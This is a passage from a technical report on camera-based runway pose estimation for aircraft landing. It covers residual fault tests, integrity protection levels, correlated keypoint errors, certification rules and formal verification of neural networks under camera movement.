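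Valentin and colleagues used 10,093 images for training and 1,261 for validation from LARD, a public collection of runway images, most of them rendered from Google Earth. They cropped each image to 224 × 224 pixels around the runway. ResNet18 had a mean error of 0.80 pixels, compared with 1.46 with a conventional output layer. The best of the three networks had a mean error of 0.50 pixels. All three processed 30 to 60 images per second on a laptop.

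The predicted standard deviations were typically about 1 pixel and matched the errors fairly well, but they were somewhat too small. Valentin and colleagues suggest increasing them by about 20% for safety-critical use. (The training loss may be part of the cause. As printed, it gives the term that penalises large standard deviations twice its weight in the Gaussian formula, which would make the predictions about 30% too small.)

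The validation images were a random sample from the same pool as the training images, so the network had probably already seen many of the runways. *LARD 2.0* (Bougacha, Delhomme and colleagues, 2026) reserves half of the airports for testing to avoid this.

On the unaltered predictions, T closely followed the theoretical distribution. Valentin and colleagues then moved the predicted far end of the runway by 184 metres, copying a mistake the network had made on one image. The resulting values of T were clearly separate from the normal ones. But they don't report a detection rate for these artificial faults, or how many of the network's own faulty outputs the test removed. A fault of 184 metres is large, so the result doesn't show how well the test catches smaller ones.

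(The printed algorithm rejects an image when the probability density of T is high, which would discard the good predictions. The accompanying text describes the test the right way round.)

### From a test to a bound

A wrong pose can pass the test if the fault is too small to trigger it or resembles a change of pose. The alert limit is the largest pose error tolerable for the operation. The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds this limit while the test passes. A protection level is the smallest alert limit that keeps the integrity risk within a stated budget.

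The system computes a protection level for each image and compares it with the alert limit. If the protection level exceeds the limit, the aircraft has to rely on other instruments. A protection level that is larger than necessary is therefore safe, but it makes the camera unavailable more often.

In *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, Beyer Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026) derive a protection level for each of the six pose numbers. In their fault model, each keypoint has either Gaussian noise of the predicted size or a fault that can move it anywhere. Faults occur independently, with a probability of 1 in 10,000 per keypoint. That rate is an assumption because neural networks, unlike navigation satellites, have no record of past faults.

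The derivation starts from a total integrity risk of 10⁻⁵ and assigns half of it to noise and half to faults. At least one of the four corners is faulty with a probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁴, so the test may miss a fault

5 × 10⁻⁶ / (4 × 10⁻⁴) = 1.25%

of the time.

The next step is to find the largest fault that the test would miss that often. With a false-alarm rate of 10⁻⁵, the threshold for T is 23.0, which corresponds to a residual of length 4.8. A fault that would produce a residual of length 7 without noise stays below this threshold about 1.25% of the time, when noise offsets part of it.

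The derivation then converts this residual into a pose error using the slope

g = (pose error caused by the fault) / (length of the residual caused by the fault).

In the height example, a 6-metre fault in one instrument moves the estimate by 3 metres and produces a residual of length √18, or 4.2, so the slope is 0.71 metres. For the runway, the method finds the direction of movement with the highest slope for each corner and uses the worst corner. The protection level is then

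PL = 7g + 4.6σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the pose number due to noise alone. Noise exceeds 4.6 standard deviations with a probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁶. With the same two factors, the protection level for the height example is about 8.2 metres, of which about 5 come from the possible fault.

### Bounds on a simulated approach

Beyer Bruvik and colleagues computed these bounds for a simulated runway 50 metres wide and 3 kilometres long, with noise of 1 pixel in a 4,000 × 3,000 image. The table shows the results at a distance of 2 kilometres.

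| Direction | Orientation estimated from the image | Orientation known |
|---|---|---|
| Along the runway | over 700 m | under 140 m |
| Sideways and vertical | 24 to 52 m | about 2.5 m and 6 m |

They give no alert limits to compare these bounds with. But the runway's edge is only 25 metres from its centre line, so a sideways bound of 24 metres or more hardly guarantees that the aircraft is over the runway.

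The second column gives results for an exactly known orientation. In practice, the orientation would come from an inertial sensor, and at 2 kilometres an error of 0.1 degrees shifts the apparent position by 3.5 metres. This is more than the sideways bound, so a usable protection level would have to include the sensor's error.

At 1 kilometre, with the orientation estimated from the image, the bound along the runway is still over 400 metres. Noise should account for less than 20 metres of this, because the near end of the runway is about 370 pixels wide at that distance, and an error of 1 pixel in its width changes the estimated distance by 2.7 metres. But if either near corner may be faulty, the width no longer measures distance reliably, and the other three corners constrain the distance poorly.

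More keypoints tighten the error bound considerably. At 1 kilometre, it falls to about 32 metres with 20 points along the runway's edges, and to under 26 metres with 30. With many points, the bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of their number, as the error of an average does when individual errors are independent. But errors along one painted line probably aren't independent, since glare or worn paint can affect the whole line.

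The noise level is also optimistic for the 2025 system, whose pixel errors refer to 224-pixel crops. A runway end 370 pixels wide would fit in a crop only after the system halved the image's width and height, so an error of one pixel in the crop would be two pixels in the original. The bounds are proportional to the noise, so they would double.

### When several corners are wrong together

If the pixel positions of the runway corners are all wrong in the same way, they can still fit a single wrong pose, like the wrongly matched window corners on the façade. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge that their test gets worse at detecting faults as the pixel errors become more correlated, and that it can't detect perfectly correlated errors at all.

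For example, glare might make the network place all four corners 20 pixels too far to the right. With the simulated camera, this looks like a turn of 0.16 degrees, so the solver adjusts its heading estimate and leaves almost no residual. Knowing the orientation would expose this error, because a sideways movement shifts the near corners four times as far as the far ones and so can't explain an equal shift of all four.

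Knowing the orientation doesn't help if the network finds the corners of a parallel runway of the same size. The estimated position is then wrong by the distance between the runways. The original LARD collection includes only airports with a single runway, so Valentin and colleagues' results don't cover this case. Bougacha and colleagues include airports with two or more runways in the new version, noting that these handle 80% of commercial air traffic.

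Errors in the surveyed coordinates also affect all corners together. Bougacha and colleagues found that a public database of runway corners was usually wrong by a few metres, and by more where airports had repainted the markings. If the whole runway is 3 metres out of place in the database, the estimated position is also 3 metres off, and the error cannot be detected from the residuals because it produces none.

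Beyer Bruvik and colleagues explain that some faults look exactly like a change of pose, so the protection level would be infinite without restrictions on the faults. They therefore assume that only a few keypoints fail at once. With four corners, the method can monitor only one fault at a time. It treats double faults as too rare to matter because it assumes that corners fail independently. At a fault rate of 1 in 10,000 per corner, the probability that two fail together is then about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

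But the 184-metre mistake in the 2025 system moved both far corners, because the network had misjudged where the runway ended. One such mistake in every 100,000 images would use up the whole risk budget of 10⁻⁵. Even if faults were independent, the risk would exceed the budget once the fault rate per corner rose above about 13 in 10,000. Beyer Bruvik and colleagues say that operational use would require a bound on the real fault rate, and they plan to estimate it from the network's failures.

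### When the predicted uncertainties are wrong

Valentin and colleagues warn that a network may be confident and badly wrong on images unlike its training data, which is why they added the residual test. But the test relies on the predicted standard deviations, so it raises too many alarms if they are too small and misses more faults if they are too large.

If the true errors in unfamiliar light are twice as large as predicted, T is four times as large on average, and about 6% of images exceed the threshold of 23.0. The other 94% pass with protection levels half as large as they should be. A system could detect the problem from the extra alarms over many images, but the test on a single image would usually miss it.

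Klushyn and colleagues observed a failure of this kind with a landing system developed at Airbus. Their network's predicted uncertainties were well calibrated on ordinary approaches. In fog at Charlotte Douglas airport, which differed from the training data, the network failed in several frames, and its predicted uncertainties didn't consistently reflect these failures. They conclude that such a system needs a separate way to detect unfamiliar images.

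Even on ordinary approaches, their uncertainties for the aircraft's position were less accurate than those for the pixels. They attribute this to two simplifications in the calculation. It treats the projection as linear, which works poorly when the runway is far away and small in the image, and it assumes that the camera's calibration is exact. The protection levels rely on the same simplifications.

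Klushyn and colleagues also optionally discard keypoints with high predicted uncertainty. This can remove bad measurements, but if the system discards one of four corners, no surplus measurements remain and the residual test can't detect errors.

The bounds also depend on very rare errors following the Gaussian distribution. The 1,261 validation images contain about 10,000 corner coordinates, too few to check how often an error exceeds 4.6 standard deviations.

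### What regulators ask of learned components

To certify aircraft software, engineers usually have to trace each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that verify it. Durand, Dubois and Moss (2023), in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, explain that this doesn't work for a neural network because its behaviour depends on millions of weights learned from data, and no single weight corresponds to a requirement. The residual test is ordinary software, so engineers can certify it in the usual way even if the network is opaque.

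The US Federal Aviation Administration and its European counterpart accept standards that permit fewer failures when the consequences are more severe. In an illustrative analysis, Durand and colleagues allow the system to give a wrong aircraft position once in 10⁷ approaches and to fail to detect the runway once in 10⁴. Demonstrating the rate for wrong positions by testing alone would take about 30 million approaches without such an error.

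Reducing the risk budget from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ would enlarge the protection levels by only about a quarter under Beyer Bruvik and colleagues' formulas. But double faults would then take up more than half of the budget, even if the individual faults are independent. The budget also covers only one image, and an approach includes many.

The EU's AI Act leaves most requirements for civil aviation to the sector's own rules, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In response to the Act, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. They cover AI that assists people (Level 1) or works with them (Level 2), as Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports.

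These specifications aren't yet in force. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026, and the agency had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general framework to individual areas of aviation. In June, the agency extended its separate guidance to more advanced automation (Level 3).

In a 2026 discussion paper, EASA expects developers to show that a system performs its intended function safely and reliably within a declared operational domain. The evidence includes robustness tests, performance monitoring, and checks that the training data are representative and correctly labelled.

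For a landing camera, the domain would include the range of approach paths, the types of runway, the light and the weather. The domain that Bougacha and colleagues define for LARD 2.0 begins 6 kilometres from the runway and allows the aircraft to be up to 3 degrees either side of the centre line. It excludes night and bad weather because some of the image sources can't simulate them.

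## What can be proved about a network when the camera moves?

Testing a landing camera at a finite number of positions can miss a failure at a position in between. Formal verification aims to cover every position by proving mathematically that, for a given set of inputs, every output of a network stays within stated limits. Engineers do this before the system goes into use, whereas a residual test checks each image in flight.

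### An interval through one layer

Suppose a tiny network receives two pixels with brightness a and b, where 0 is black and 1 is white, and computes

h₁ = max(0, 2a − b), h₂ = max(0, b − a), score = h₁ − 2h₂.

A positive score means "runway". For a = 0.5 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.6.

If each pixel may change by up to 0.1, a is between 0.4 and 0.6 and b is between 0.3 and 0.5. Then 2a − b is between 0.3 and 0.9, and b − a is between −0.3 and 0.1, so h₂ is between 0 and 0.1. The score is therefore at least 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, which proves that the network answers "runway" for every pair of pixel values in these ranges.

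If each pixel may change by 0.15, the same calculation gives a lower limit of −0.25, and the proof fails. The network can go wrong here, because a = 0.35 and b = 0.55 give that score. In larger networks, intervals often give limits that no input reaches. For any x between 0 and 1, x − x is 0, but interval arithmetic lets the two x's vary separately and gives a range from −1 to 1. A failed proof is therefore evidence of a wrong answer only if the program also finds an input that causes one.

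### Pixels that move together

Most proofs about image networks let every pixel change independently by a small amount. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), describes one benchmark that allows each pixel to change by 1/255 of the brightness range. A small turn of the camera can move the edge of a white marking onto a pixel that showed dark asphalt. That pixel then changes by most of the range, so such a proof doesn't cover the turn.

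Raising the allowance enough to include the turn doesn't help, because the set then includes nearly every picture, even static and other scenes. In the two-pixel example, suppose a camera movement changes both pixels by the same amount s, between −0.15 and 0.15. Then 2a − b is 0.6 + s, b − a is always −0.1, and the score is between 0.45 and 0.75. The answer is safe for this movement, although independent changes of the same size could reverse it. To prove this, the verifier has to account for how each pixel depends on the movement.

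### From camera pose to pixel values

Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, work out this dependence for flat scenes. When a camera moves in front of a plane, its picture changes by a homography, the same kind of matrix that RoRD uses for its top-down views:

H = K (R − t nᵀ/d) K⁻¹.

K contains the focal length and the image centre, R and t are the camera's rotation and translation, n is the direction the plane faces, and d is its distance from the original camera. To find a pixel's new brightness, the method uses the inverse of H to locate the point in the original photograph that the pixel now shows, then takes a weighted average of the four original pixels nearest that point.

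For a sideways turn by an angle ψ, the horizontal position of that point simplifies to

u₀ = x_c + f tan(α + ψ),

where x_c is the centre column, f is the focal length in pixels, and α is the angle between the viewing axis and the pixel's line of sight. A picture 32 pixels wide with a 60° field of view has a focal length of about 28 pixels, so a turn of 1 degree shifts its centre by about half a pixel.

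A homography exactly describes how the image of a flat surface, such as a road sign or runway markings, changes when the camera moves in any way. It is also exact for a scene of any shape if the camera only rotates about its optical centre, because nearby objects then don't shift against distant ones. If the camera changes position, a hangar beside the runway shifts differently in the image from the ground and can hide other things, so one homography can't describe both.

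Even an exact homography can't supply what comes into view at the edge of the picture. Durand and colleagues fill the gap either with black or with a mirrored part of the image. In one test on small photographs, with turns of up to 2.5 degrees, the proof succeeded for 34% of images with black edges and 42% with mirrored ones.

### Turning samples into a proof

The formula gives a pixel's brightness at any one angle, but a range contains infinitely many angles, so the program computes the brightness at some of them and uses a Lipschitz bound for the rest. The bound is a number L such that the brightness changes by at most L per degree. Near the centre of the 32-pixel picture, the image moves about 0.5 pixels per degree, and the brightness changes by at most 1 from one pixel to the next, so L = 0.5 is large enough. If the program computes the brightness every 0.1 degrees, every angle is within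 0.05 degrees of a computed one, and the brightness there is within 0.025 of the computed value.

The program next fits a line under the computed values. It uses L to calculate how far this line could rise above the true curve anywhere in the range, then lowers the line by that amount plus a small tolerance. It places a line above the curve in the same way. Strongly curved ranges get two line segments on each side. The true brightness then lies between the lines at every angle. Because the lines are functions of the camera's angle, the verifier retains much of the information about how pixels change together.

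Durand and colleagues applied this to three kinds of image classifier, with 100 test images for each. The table shows how often they could prove that the answer stays the same.

| Rotation of up to 5° | Handwritten digits | Small photographs | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-plane | 61% | 69% | 0% |
| Sideways | 25% | 7% | 0% |
| Up or down | 5% | 10% | 0% |

Whether the proof succeeds depends heavily on the range of camera movement it has to cover. For images of digits and sideways turns of the camera, it succeeded for 76% of images at a range of 1 degree and for none at 10 degrees.

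They also tested a network that decides whether a runway is in view. They trained it on LARD images reduced to 32 × 32 pixels, to keep verification feasible, and it classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. They could prove it robust for only 16% of the images they tried when the camera moved by up to 10 centimetres, and for 1% when the camera rotated by up to 1 degree. Augmenting the training images with random rotations of up to 10 degrees didn't make the network provably robust.

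The figures count successful proofs, and the paper doesn't report how often a real movement changed the answer, so they don't establish the vulnerabilities to camera motion that Durand and colleagues describe. The lines also let each pixel vary somewhat independently. In the tests on digits, photographs and signs, this tolerance was 0.01 of the brightness range, or about 2.6/255, which is more than the entire allowance in the competition benchmark above. For traffic signs, 178 of 600 attempts ran out of time.

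The result for 10 centimetres is especially doubtful as evidence that the network is unstable. From 100 metres above the ground, moving the camera 10 centimetres sideways shifts the runway by less than 0.02 pixels in a 32-pixel picture. If the test used heights like that, loose bounds seem a likelier cause of most of the failures than real changes in the network's output.

Each proof varies only one of the six pose parameters, while a real aircraft changes all six at once. The networks are also classifiers, whose output should stay the same when the camera moves. A localisation network's output should change by as much as the camera moves, so a proof must instead show that the estimate stays close to the true pose across the whole range of movement.

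### Which poses could have produced this image?

*Perception with Guarantees* (Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, 2026) computes from an image a set of poses that is certain to contain the true one. It does this with reachability analysis rather than a trained network. Reachability analysis encloses everything a system could produce from a given set of starting conditions. Here the system is a camera, and the starting conditions are its possible poses.

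The method needs a target made of flat polygons, such as the number painted on a runway. The target's dimensions and the camera's focal length must be known, though the method can allow for some error in both. The camera is an event camera, which records changes in brightness and is good at detecting edges. Its image is reduced to pixels that are on or off. The target must be clearly visible and the only object in the image. Noise may flip a limited number of pixels, but it must not erase the target's edges.

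Before use, the program divides the possible poses into boxes. For each box, it calculates every pixel the target could cover from any pose in that box. Suppose a sign 1 metre wide faces a camera with a focal length of 500 pixels, and its image is 100 pixels wide, give or take one. From 6 to 7 metres away, the sign could cover at most 83 pixels, so the program rejects that box. From 3 to 4 metres, it would cover at least 125 pixels. The observed image fits within the pixels the sign could cover from that distance, but the pixels where the sign's corners would have to be are unlit, so the program rejects this box too.

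The boxes from 4 to 5 and from 5 to 6 metres remain. The program then uses the corners to narrow them. Within a box, each corner's image position is nearly linear in the pose, with a bounded error, so the program can convert the lit pixels near the corner into linear limits on the pose. In this example, these limits restrict the distance to between 4.95 and 5.05 metres.

The next table gives averages for 100 simulated landing images and 138 real images of a road sign. The volume is the certified set's share of all the poses considered.

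| Target | Time per image | Volume |
|---|---|---|
| Runway number "30", simulated | 2.8 s | 0.16% |
| Runway letter "R", simulated | 2.1 s | 0.30% |
| Runway stripes, simulated | 2.1 s | 0.64% |
| Road sign, raw images | 3.4 s | 5.5% |
| Road sign, noise reduced | 2.1 s | 1.2% |

The certified set contained the true pose every time, but the volumes make the sets sound smaller than they are because a pose has six dimensions. If a set shrank equally in all six, a volume of 1.2% would still leave about 48% of each range (0.48⁶ ≈ 0.012). For the road sign, that would be about half a metre in each direction, if the paper's lengths are in metres. For the runway number, a volume of 0.16% would leave 34% of each range, or 34 of the 100 metres considered from side to side. The real sets may be much narrower in some directions, but we can't tell which from the volume.

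The paper's conclusion gives the running time as "just over a second", but the closest result is 1.5 seconds, for images of 100 × 100 pixels. An aircraft flying at 60 metres per second covers about 130 metres in 2.1 seconds, so by the time the set is ready, it describes an earlier position. Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff expect a faster programming language and a graphics processor to reduce the running time.

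Unlike a conformal bound, this guarantee has no failure probability and doesn't require exchangeability, but it applies only when its assumptions are true. One of these is a limit on noise, which the researchers set at 1% of the pixels for the real images, based on what they had observed. The guarantee wouldn't apply to a noisier image.

### Earlier certificates for pose

Santa Cruz and Shoukry's 2023 landing estimator had a similar aim, which *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes as a network that predicts an aircraft's position relative to the runway directly from an image, with a certified limit on the error. The method represented the camera as a neural network too, so that one verification could cover both the camera and the estimator. According to Ladner, Shoukry and Althoff, the method didn't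 cover all six pose numbers.

Luo and colleagues verify a trained network together with the geometric solver that follows it. Their example is a parked aeroplane photographed from above, with 23 keypoints on its surface. They first work out how far each keypoint can move in the image before the pose error exceeds a chosen limit. In the simulated landing described earlier, an error of 1 pixel in the runway's width changed the estimated distance by 2.7 metres. To keep the distance error below about 8 metres, each of the two near corners could be off by at most 1.5 pixels.

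The network produces a heat map for each keypoint, and the verifier must prove that the highest value always falls on one of the allowed pixels. Luo and colleagues treat each pixel as a class so that they can use verifiers written for classifiers. They also replace softmax, which turns scores into probabilities and is difficult to verify, with simple averaging. The verifier therefore checks a modified network, and they analyse separately which properties carry over to the original.

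Their set of inputs contains every blend of a few chosen images:

X = α₀X₀ + α₁X₁ + … + αₙXₙ,

where the weights α are at least 0 and add up to 1. Blending a photograph with a darker copy gives every brightness in between, so the set is exact for dimming. It works badly for camera movement. An equal blend of two pictures taken 10 pixels apart shows two faint aeroplanes, whereas a camera halfway between would see one.

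### How large a network?

Thirteen programs took part in the 2026 competition. The best one, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. It proved the required property in 1,982 of them and found a counterexample in the other 1,182.

The main track included 400 problems on image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million weights. α,β-CROWN failed on 209 problems in total, so it must have solved at least 191 of these 400. Programs can therefore now verify at least some properties of networks that size. The largest network, VGGNet16, has 138 million weights, but only 18 problems use it, and the overall totals don't show whether any program solved one. Some of those 18 problems change only a single pixel.

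The gap is much wider for transformers, which current localisation systems often use. The benchmark's two image-classification transformers have at most 76,000 weights each, about a four-thousandth of the 303 million in the DINOv3 model that REDI-Match builds on.

What can be proved depends on the number of inputs as well as the number of weights. One benchmark has networks with up to 68 million weights but only five inputs. Part of each network draws a road scene with a vehicle at a requested distance, and the rest estimates the distance from that picture. The task is to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance, which resembles pose estimation much more than classification does. However, a proof would cover only the pictures that the network can draw.

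The competition also has a benchmark for camera movement, MetaRoom, with classifiers of up to 7.4 million weights. It uses detailed 3D scans of rooms, so the scenes don't need to be flat. The movements are tiny, for example 0.01 millimetres or 0.00025 degrees. That rotation is 1/4,000 of the runway classifier's 1 degree. The verifier receives only a separate brightness range for each pixel.

A proof also depends on the correctness of the program that produces it. In the competition's main track, eight of the thirteen programs gave at least one wrong answer or claimed a counterexample without supplying a valid one. Durand and colleagues extend an earlier algorithm and list a correction to its code, which had left a term out of the Lipschitz bound L. If L is too small, the true brightness can cross a line that is supposed to bound it. The competition's organisers would eventually like programs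 to output proofs that others can check.

### Outside the model

Each of Durand and colleagues' proofs covers small camera movements around one photograph. It doesn't show that the network's answer for that photograph was right, so a network could match the photograph to the wrong street and provably keep doing so as the camera moves.

Engineers need a new proof from a new photograph when snow covers the runway, when a new hangar appears beside it, or when the camera moves outside the proved range. At any one height, the approach area in LARD 2.0 covers about 1.9 square kilometres. If each proof covered a square 10 centimetres wide, engineers would need about 190 million photographs for a single height, camera orientation and lighting condition.

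Certified pose sets also depend on the real scene matching the model. If snow hides half of a painted "30", there may be no pose that fits the image. The program would then return an empty set, which would at least reveal the problem. But if the visible half looks like the whole number from another angle, the set will be wrong. An intact "30" at a different airport gives a correct pose relative to the wrong runway.
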